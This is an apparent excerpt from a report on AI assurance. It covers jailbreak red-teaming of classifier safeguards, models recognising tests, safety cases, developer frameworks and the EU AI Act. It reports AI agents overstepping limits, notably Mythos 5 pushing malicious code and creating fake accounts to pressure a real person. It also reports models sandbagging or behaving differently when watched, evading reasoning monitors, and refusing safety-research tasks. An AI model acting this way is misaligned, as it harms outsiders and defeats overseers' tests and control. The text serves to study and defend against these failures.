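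In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public version for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

Participants in the public test found a universal jailbreak, which those in the closed test had not done in more hours. The public test was easier in some ways, since an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Luck may also have played a part. If participants found universal jailbreaks at random, on average once every 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

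*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four later versions, again with eight questions. The paper calls a flaw high-risk if exploiting it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
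| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, which made it far more practical than the version in the closed test.

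The downward trend is encouraging, but the last figure rests on a single flaw. If attempts were independent, a system as weak as the first one in the table would still produce no more than one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The results for the third version show more clearly that many attempts by one group can miss flaws that people with other skills and tools find. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

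### How long safeguards hold

A safeguard that resists attack today may fail when someone invents a better method. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation changes how to interpret the hours in a red-team report, because a program may do an expert's week of work in much less time and can run on many computers at once.

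In October 2026 AISI published a study of a different safeguard, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data for protein models that anyone can download. AISI found this effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. The developer of such a model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of an online service can update its filters after a new attack appears.

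### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It threatens every claim based on tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still behave badly in deployment.

It can be surprisingly easy for an AI agent to work out who is testing it. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the agent, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial precautions.

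UK AISI's most detailed evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models that had access to the real internet. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the exercise in this way, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner to accept it.

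*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs.

This large apparent improvement may come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it appeared much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

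A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those, and it misbehaves at rate p in the rest, testers will observe a failure rate of

(1 − a) × p.

By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests, only 30 runs would be informative, and the limit would rise to 10%. If it recognised all of them, the runs would give no limit for real use.

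A rate of zero can have other causes. GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles. Models can also avoid failure by refusing to take part. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports that two of the four models tested for sabotage often refused to engage with the safety research. Those refusals are little evidence of what the models would do if they took part.

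A model can also look worse than it is if it recognises a simulation, since an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake. The attacks still broke its instructions. Nobody knows whether it would attack more or less often if it believed the setting was real.

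OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own test, the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-5.6 Sol trying to deliver malicious code in only 7% of runs. The tests used different tasks and counted different things, and OpenAI had designed its test around one of its own earlier incidents. Both results can be correct, but neither shows which model is generally better at staying within its instructions.

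The problem of models recognising tests is likely to grow. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026) found more signs that the newer model recognised evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model recognises more of the tests.

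### Replaying real work

One remedy is to start a test from a real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. Long-running agents periodically summarise their work to save space, so the researchers could edit this summary and let the model continue from it. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the replies from the model's tools.

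They removed text that misleadingly described the project's owner as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked whether an attack would harm a real person. With enough clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said yes, but it attacked when they let it continue. Five other models showed the same mismatch. A red team that only interviewed these models would have reached the wrong conclusion.

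Replays let testers change one fact at a time and see what difference it makes. If testers choose past tasks at random, they can also estimate how often a failure occurs in ordinary work. But replays cover only situations like those already on record, and the simulated replies may reveal that the model is being tested, which is why AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned a possible alignment test, so the replay could not fully rule out that the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

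Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in the company's internal use. They therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model states that nothing is real. The figure could also serve as a baseline for checking realism. If a model mentions simulation far more often in a replay than in real work, it has probably detected something artificial in the replay.

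### What a clean result is worth

Red-teaming gives better evidence of how hard it is to cause a failure than of whether failures exist. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the four universal jailbreaks of the first version took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for the second version took 100 hours. Those figures could help a company decide whether its safeguards would discourage an amateur, but they don't rule out success by a well-funded group. In real use, a company can also watch for repeated attempts and update its filters, which makes causing a failure even harder.

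However, later attacks can take less effort than the first success, because an attacker can publish a jailbreak for others to copy. Effort is also the wrong measure for failures without an attacker, such as the hospital's agent misreading a child's weight.

A careful report therefore keeps its conditions next to its result. Six days after publishing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded its limitations to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is a good general caution, but a buyer also needs the particulars. The hospital's supplier could replace "assured against overdoses" with something like this:

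> In March, eight testers, three of them pharmacists, spent about 400 hours trying to make version 3.1 of the agent order doses above the limit in the hospital's dose table. They could alter patient records and messages, and could read the agent's reasoning. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded. In 12% of attempts, the agent's reasoning mentioned that this might be a test. The testers did not try orders for children, or attacks spread over more than one day. The supplier has not repeated the tests on later versions.

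The hospital could then see that it needs another test before it uses the agent on the children's ward.

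## Safety cases and how confidence in them is judged

The hospital's fifth supplier offered a safety case, a structured argument that its agent is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The evidence can include any of the guarantees described so far. The supplier could cite the proof about the gate, the bound from 3,000 clean orders and the red-team report, and argue that together they make the risk of an overdose low enough.

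Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. In the hospital's case, the parts might be:

- **Context:** version 3.1 of the agent, on adult wards, with a pharmacist on duty.
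- **Claim:** the risk of a fatal overdose is acceptably low.
- **Argument:** an overdose reaches a patient only if the agent orders it, the gate passes it and the pharmacist misses it, and this combination is very rare.
- **Evidence:** the proof about the gate, the test results and the pharmacy's error records.
- **Defeater:** pharmacists may check orders less carefully once they know that a gate has already checked them.

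A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The supplier could answer this one by planting wrong orders and counting how many the pharmacists catch. Until someone answers it, neither the claim about pharmacists nor the main claim that depends on it has any support.

### "Acceptably safe"

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil, railways, military aircraft and healthcare later adopted them. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for its intended use and surroundings.

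An "acceptably safe" system still carries some risk. A nuclear plant, for example, always has some chance of a radioactive spill. British regulators commonly require operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Someone must therefore judge when the cost of further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, at which point the operator may stop adding them.

The argument itself also involves judgement. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a widely cited method for building safety cases, in which each conclusion should follow logically from its premises, as in a proof. But the premises are only "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is too. The owner of a safety case therefore has to defend it as a judgement, and a good reviewer can accept every step of the logic but reject the conclusion because they doubt a premise.

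### Arguments about AI systems

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a developer might make into four types.

In an inability argument, a developer claims that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. A red team lists the ways the system or its users might cause one. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier to run than the real thing, but that any system capable of the real thing should pass. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained on them. In a control argument, the developer makes a similar claim about a system restricted by safeguards.

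In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably won't. The developer has to show that the system behaved well in a wide range of tests and will continue to do so. This is difficult because tests can miss rare inputs and differ from real use. A deference argument relies on AI advisers to judge whether other systems are safe, once there is good reason to think the advisers' judgement is at least as reliable as human decision-makers'.

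Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, then to trustworthiness and finally to deference as systems become more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail, because both require a system's abilities to stay below some level. The arguments that will have to replace them are the hardest to support. Clymer and colleagues say that trustworthiness arguments will probably need fundamental advances in research, and the sketch based on debate is an early attempt at such an argument. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

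### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument about hacking in detail. In their example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, wants to attack critical infrastructure. The question is whether the AI system could raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

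| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Judgement: someone outside the case decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Kinds of attack | The system would not help with known kinds of attack, and new kinds pose no unacceptable risk | True by definition that every attack is known or new. Judgement: the developer would notice and stop new kinds in time |
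| Scenarios | The system cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding and exploiting weaknesses in infrastructure | Judgement: the list of scenarios includes the easiest ways to do harm |
| Proxy tasks | The system scores below the apprentice threshold on two sets of hacking puzzles | Judgement: a system that fails the puzzles would also fail to help in a real attack, and the threshold is in the right place |
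| Test set-up | It stays below the threshold in every chosen kind of test | Judgement: these kinds of test cover the ways attackers would use it |
| Result | It got a particular score | Measurement, plus a check for errors |
| Full effort | The score reflects everything the system can do | Judgement: the testers tried hard enough, and the system did not hold back |

Measurement settles only one step, the score, though experiments can inform some of the judgements. For example, testers can set the threshold by giving the puzzles to real apprentices. But volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals, and a company that wants to release its product has a reason to choose puzzles that the system does badly on.

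Goemans and colleagues assume three claims without evidence. The first, that every attack is either known or new, is harmless. The second is that nothing matters about the proxy tasks except the choice of puzzles and the threshold. The third is that a test can understate a system's ability only if the testers make too little effort or the system deliberately underperforms. A reviewer might reasonably want evidence for the second and third.

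Nobody can test a system for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks and take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: the harm might come faster than the response, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

The template is now dated in two ways. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance, but newer models often recognise tests, which gives them the opportunity. The inability claim would also be hard to make for the strongest models of 2026, since Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Goemans and colleagues wrote the template to spell out an argument that developers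 were already making implicitly whenever they released a model based on its test results, and never presented it as a guarantee of safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch, with a similar warning that such a case might not be sufficient or sound.

### Combining premises

Suppose the top claim of a safety case depends on ten premises, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

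0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

If the reviewers don't know how the premises are related, they can add up the doubts instead. Ten doubts of 5% come to at most 50%, so the probability that all ten premises are true is at least

1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

If a safety case depends on ten premises, each judged 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. It is 50% if no two premises can be false at the same time, and 95% if they are all true or all false together. If a premise is false, the case no longer shows that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe.

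*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both rules to one part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more. The paper gives these claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% on the available evidence. Four further premises connect the evidence to the claims and the claims to one another. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about 20%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

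To be 95% confident in this one claim, reviewers would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven parts. The full case has many more parts. Multiplying the seven confidences together assumes the parts are independent. According to the paper, that is doubtful here because the same team, on the same budget, might be responsible for detecting attacks, revising the case and shutting the system down.

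Developers can raise confidence by giving two separate arguments for the same claim. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chances are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But if half of each 10% comes from the chance that a shared assumption is false, the chance that both arguments are wrong rises to about 5.3%, because both fail when that assumption is false.

### Why separate arguments fail together

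Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Airbus and Swedish State Railways were already using pairs of programs, with a safe fallback if the two disagreed. The calculations behind the idea assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

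Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. In two cases, eight versions failed.

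One of the shared mistakes involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can be in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the students had instructions not to discuss the project and versions from the two universities failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

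Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper studied one fairly small program and concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

An AI safety case can have the same weakness. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that this would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of the model's own circumstances. Tests suggested that the model lacked both, and by this argument lacking either would be enough to prevent such harm.

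*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two arguments share a weakness, because a model that deliberately did badly could fail both sets of tests, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The review also found that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than one would expect from their number.

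### Putting numbers on judgements

The rules for combining probabilities require initial estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explores one way to get them, which is to have language models play a panel of experts. Other people can then repeat the process and get similar answers, which is rarely possible with human experts. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong. If a single model plays every expert, the experts may all make the same mistakes, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

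Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried comparing how likely the test results would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a model without a dangerous skill fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that has the skill but hides it fails 90% of the time. A failed test then raises the odds that the model lacks the skill by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. The reviewers did not publish numbers for DeepMind's case, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

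People can also adjust numbers to get the answer they want. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that confidence figures can create an illusion of rigour. In the example with ten independent premises, raising confidence in each from 95% to 99% would raise overall confidence from about 60% to 90%. Few experts could explain why a judgement such as "these puzzles represent real hacking" deserves 99% instead of 95%.

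*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case whose top claim sets a target of 1 in 10,000. According to the case's table of defeaters, nobody derived this figure or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. The table also lists an unresolved concern that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. Disclosing these gaps is a good way to present a weak number, but someone who read only the top claim could easily mistake the target for a result.

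The calculations are more useful for finding weak premises. In the seven-day example, raising the 60% figure for detecting attacks to 95% would increase the total from about 20% to about 32%, while raising the 90% figure for revising the safety case to 95% would increase it only to about 21%. The developer should therefore work on detection first, even if none of the figures is exact.

### Paper safety

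Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the engineering practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and bird-strike testing is only one step. In AI, safety cases are mostly arguments made at deployment that a finished model is safe because testers found no serious problem.

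The York researchers want developers to argue from earlier decisions too, such as what they left out of the training data or whether managers considered the risks of a new design before anyone built it. They also criticise details of existing work, such as the cyber template's claim about new kinds of attack, which rests directly on evidence with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

One reply is that engineers can predict how an engine will behave from its design, but nobody can do this for a language model. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. An argument from design will therefore be weaker for AI than for aircraft, but it is still valuable because evidence about development is less likely to fail for the same reason as evidence from tests. A model that recognises tests can distort its results,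 but it can't change the record of how its developer trained it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power never rely on product testing alone.

A safety case that covers a system's whole life can still be poor. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what people already believe, and they worry that AI developers could produce such cases too.

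### Safety cases or risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that asking researchers to make the case for safety is likely to distort their thinking, especially when the company would probably go ahead without a good case and wants to look as good as possible. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report, which collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, staff interviews and risks that nobody can rule out. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would review the report and check what the company had removed from the public version.

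Greenblatt also doubts that companies could produce a strong enough safety case in time. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, Greenblatt gives it less than a 20% chance of convincingly arguing that the AI poses less than a 0.25% risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Even with unusually favourable evidence, Greenblatt would put the chance that such a model was secretly working against its developers at about 3%. Other safeguards would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of 12 to bring it down to 0.25%.

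The main objection is about the burden of proof. A lack of evidence counts against release if a developer must show that its model is safe, but a developer that only has to report the risks it knows about can avoid looking for problems and publish a reassuring report. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that criticism of a bad case would be enough to make anyone act. One compromise in the essay is to include the safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can criticise it.

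Defenders of safety cases can point to the outside review of DeepMind's. The company had written down its premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

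The reviewers define severe harm as starting at $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than that, but CrowdStrike's update did more than $1 billion of damage in the UK alone. Six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, found this weakness with very little help from DeepMind. They could do so because DeepMind had published its reasoning. If it had published only the test scores, the premise might have stayed hidden.

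The review also gives some support to Greenblatt's view. Exposing a weak premise in a safety case does little good if nobody has to respond, and the reviewers couldn't tell from the public documents whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But writing three arguments against DeepMind's safety case helped Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues find new doubts. Because so many premises in an AI safety case are judgements, it seems worth assigning someone to argue the other side.

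### What developers publish

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which some laws now require, and documents about particular models. The frameworks and the model documents contain different kinds of claims, and different people review them.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to what Greenblatt proposed. The first one under the latest version of its policy is 104 pages long and covers several catastrophic risks. A commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends adding a section on "Risks Not Considered", because the report omits some risks without explaining why. METR reviewed the company's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

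Google DeepMind's framework is mainly about abilities. It sets critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the company checks whether a model has reached them. If a model stays below an earlier warning threshold, DeepMind assumes any models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the critical level. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues are uneasy about this because some of the abilities, such as situational awareness, also make a product more useful, which gives the company a reason to increase them. They add that the three categories omit combined risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

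The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires safeguards for models that cross them. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The company publishes test results in system cards, and outside organisations such as SecureBio test some models before release.

A claim that a model is below a threshold is easier to check than a claim that its overall risk is low, but the public learns less from it. At all three companies, outside reviewers can criticise the evidence but can't stop a release, whereas the regulators who licensed the Sizewell B reactor could have refused to.

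### A promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

The promise had always been conditional. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without them. There is also a serious argument for the change. Greenblatt had argued that a relatively responsible company might do more good by staying at the frontier, where it could use its own models to reduce the risks from less careful rivals. Critics can answer that a promise to stop matters most when rivals are going ahead, because a company is most tempted to continue then.

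The change removed a premise from any safety case that relied on Anthropic to stop if its safeguards proved inadequate, though it did not make any of the company's models more dangerous or falsify any test result. The cyber template relies on a similar promise, that the developer will take its system offline if a new kind of attack appears. A reviewer can test whether the shutdown procedure works, but not whether the developer will use it when a profitable product is at stake.

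## How laws and officials use the language of assurance

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. Laws bind developers more firmly, but they rarely require anyone to guarantee that an AI system is safe. Most require a company to judge that a risk is acceptable, take reasonable precautions, or be honest about what it has done. Lawmakers sometimes use the word "guarantee" only to say that they aren't requiring one. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies must now help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy".

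### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

Apart from its outright bans, the AI Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems. An agent that orders medicines would probably count as one, because EU law treats much medical software as a medical device. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text on risk management, a supplier must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and address the rest through safeguards, information and training. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

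The article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice the supplier judges first, and a certifier or a public authority may later disagree. The supplier must test its system against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but the article contains no numbers. One supplier could choose a limit of 1 overdose in 1,000 orders and another a limit of 1 in a million, and each could argue that its threshold was appropriate. For a hospital that writes 1,000 orders a day, the first limit allows about 365 overdoses a year and the second about one every three years. Setting the threshold in advance is still useful, because it stops a supplier from looking at the results and then choosing a threshold that its agent passes.

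Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. For example, the developer may have no duty under this article to address the risk that a ward has too few nurses for anyone to notice a patient's reaction to a drug.

The wording on accuracy is just as flexible. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors. The supplier must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This declaration may be the most useful part for the hospital, which can compare the declared figure with its own records.

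None of these requirements applies to the hospital's supplier yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group. Until then, the supplier must still comply with the law on medical devices. A type of system that is on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

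Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also prohibits general-purpose image tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless the developer has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the explanatory text of the European Union's amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A developer could therefore comply with the ban even if its tool sometimes produced one.

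### Presumption of conformity

A supplier may find it easier to follow a detailed standard than to argue about what "appropriate" means. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the Act. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the Act's requirements (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

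According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof from the supplier to the authorities, who have to show that the system doesn't comply.

This legal status is not evidence that a system is safe. Suppose two suppliers sell identical agents, and only one follows the standard. The agents order overdoses at the same rate, so patients are equally safe with either. The only difference is who would have to prove what in an investigation. Following a good standard may well lead companies to build safer products, but the evidence for that would have to come from the products. The FAQ blurs this distinction by saying that standards help developers meet "the highest safety standards", when the Act requires only acceptable risk and appropriate accuracy.

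So far the presumption covers very little. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard had appeared. That standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It concerns Article 17 of the Act, on how a company manages quality, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). A supplier could keep excellent records and train its staff well and still sell an agent that is wrong too often. No harmonised standard yet lets a supplier presume that its agent's accuracy is appropriate. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which create the same presumption for the requirements they cover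 (European Commission, *Article 41*).

One of the first announcements omitted these limits. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), which the British standards body published on 23 July, describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard did not yet provide that presumption, because the Commission had not published the reference. The European standards bodies expected publication "later in 2026", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Even after October, a company that follows the standard can't presume that it complies with the whole Act.

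It matters who writes these documents and how, because they can determine who has to prove what. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in late November for the Commission to be more open about the process.

### Safety margins in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. Signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the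 Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models.

The Code lets developers decide what risk is acceptable but prescribes how to decide. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer must explain in its published framework how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why this method is sound. It then compares the model with the tiers, allowing for a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must first add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take other suitable measures, and then reassess the risk.

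The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated its abilities, or that the safeguards fail. Suppose a developer decides that a model reaches a dangerous tier when it scores 60% on a set of laboratory problems. Better prompting has raised the scores of similar models by up to 10 points, and new tools have raised them by up to 5 more. The developer could therefore set its limit 15 points lower, at 45%. A model that scored 50% would be below the tier but inside the margin, so the developer would have to do more before releasing it.

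The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and a margin only protects against errors up to its own size. If a model deliberately scored 30 points below its ability, a margin of 15 points would not be enough. Past results are also a poor guide to errors that nobody has measured. Still, a margin makes the developer state how wrong it thinks its tests could be, and outsiders can challenge that figure.

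The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) uses "assurance" in a different sense from most of the technical literature. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The people responsible for risk assurance check whether the company's way of managing risk is adequate, a job similar to internal audit. A company could truthfully report that it has "risk assurance in place" without any assurance, in the engineering sense, that its model is safe.

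### Published frameworks in California and New York

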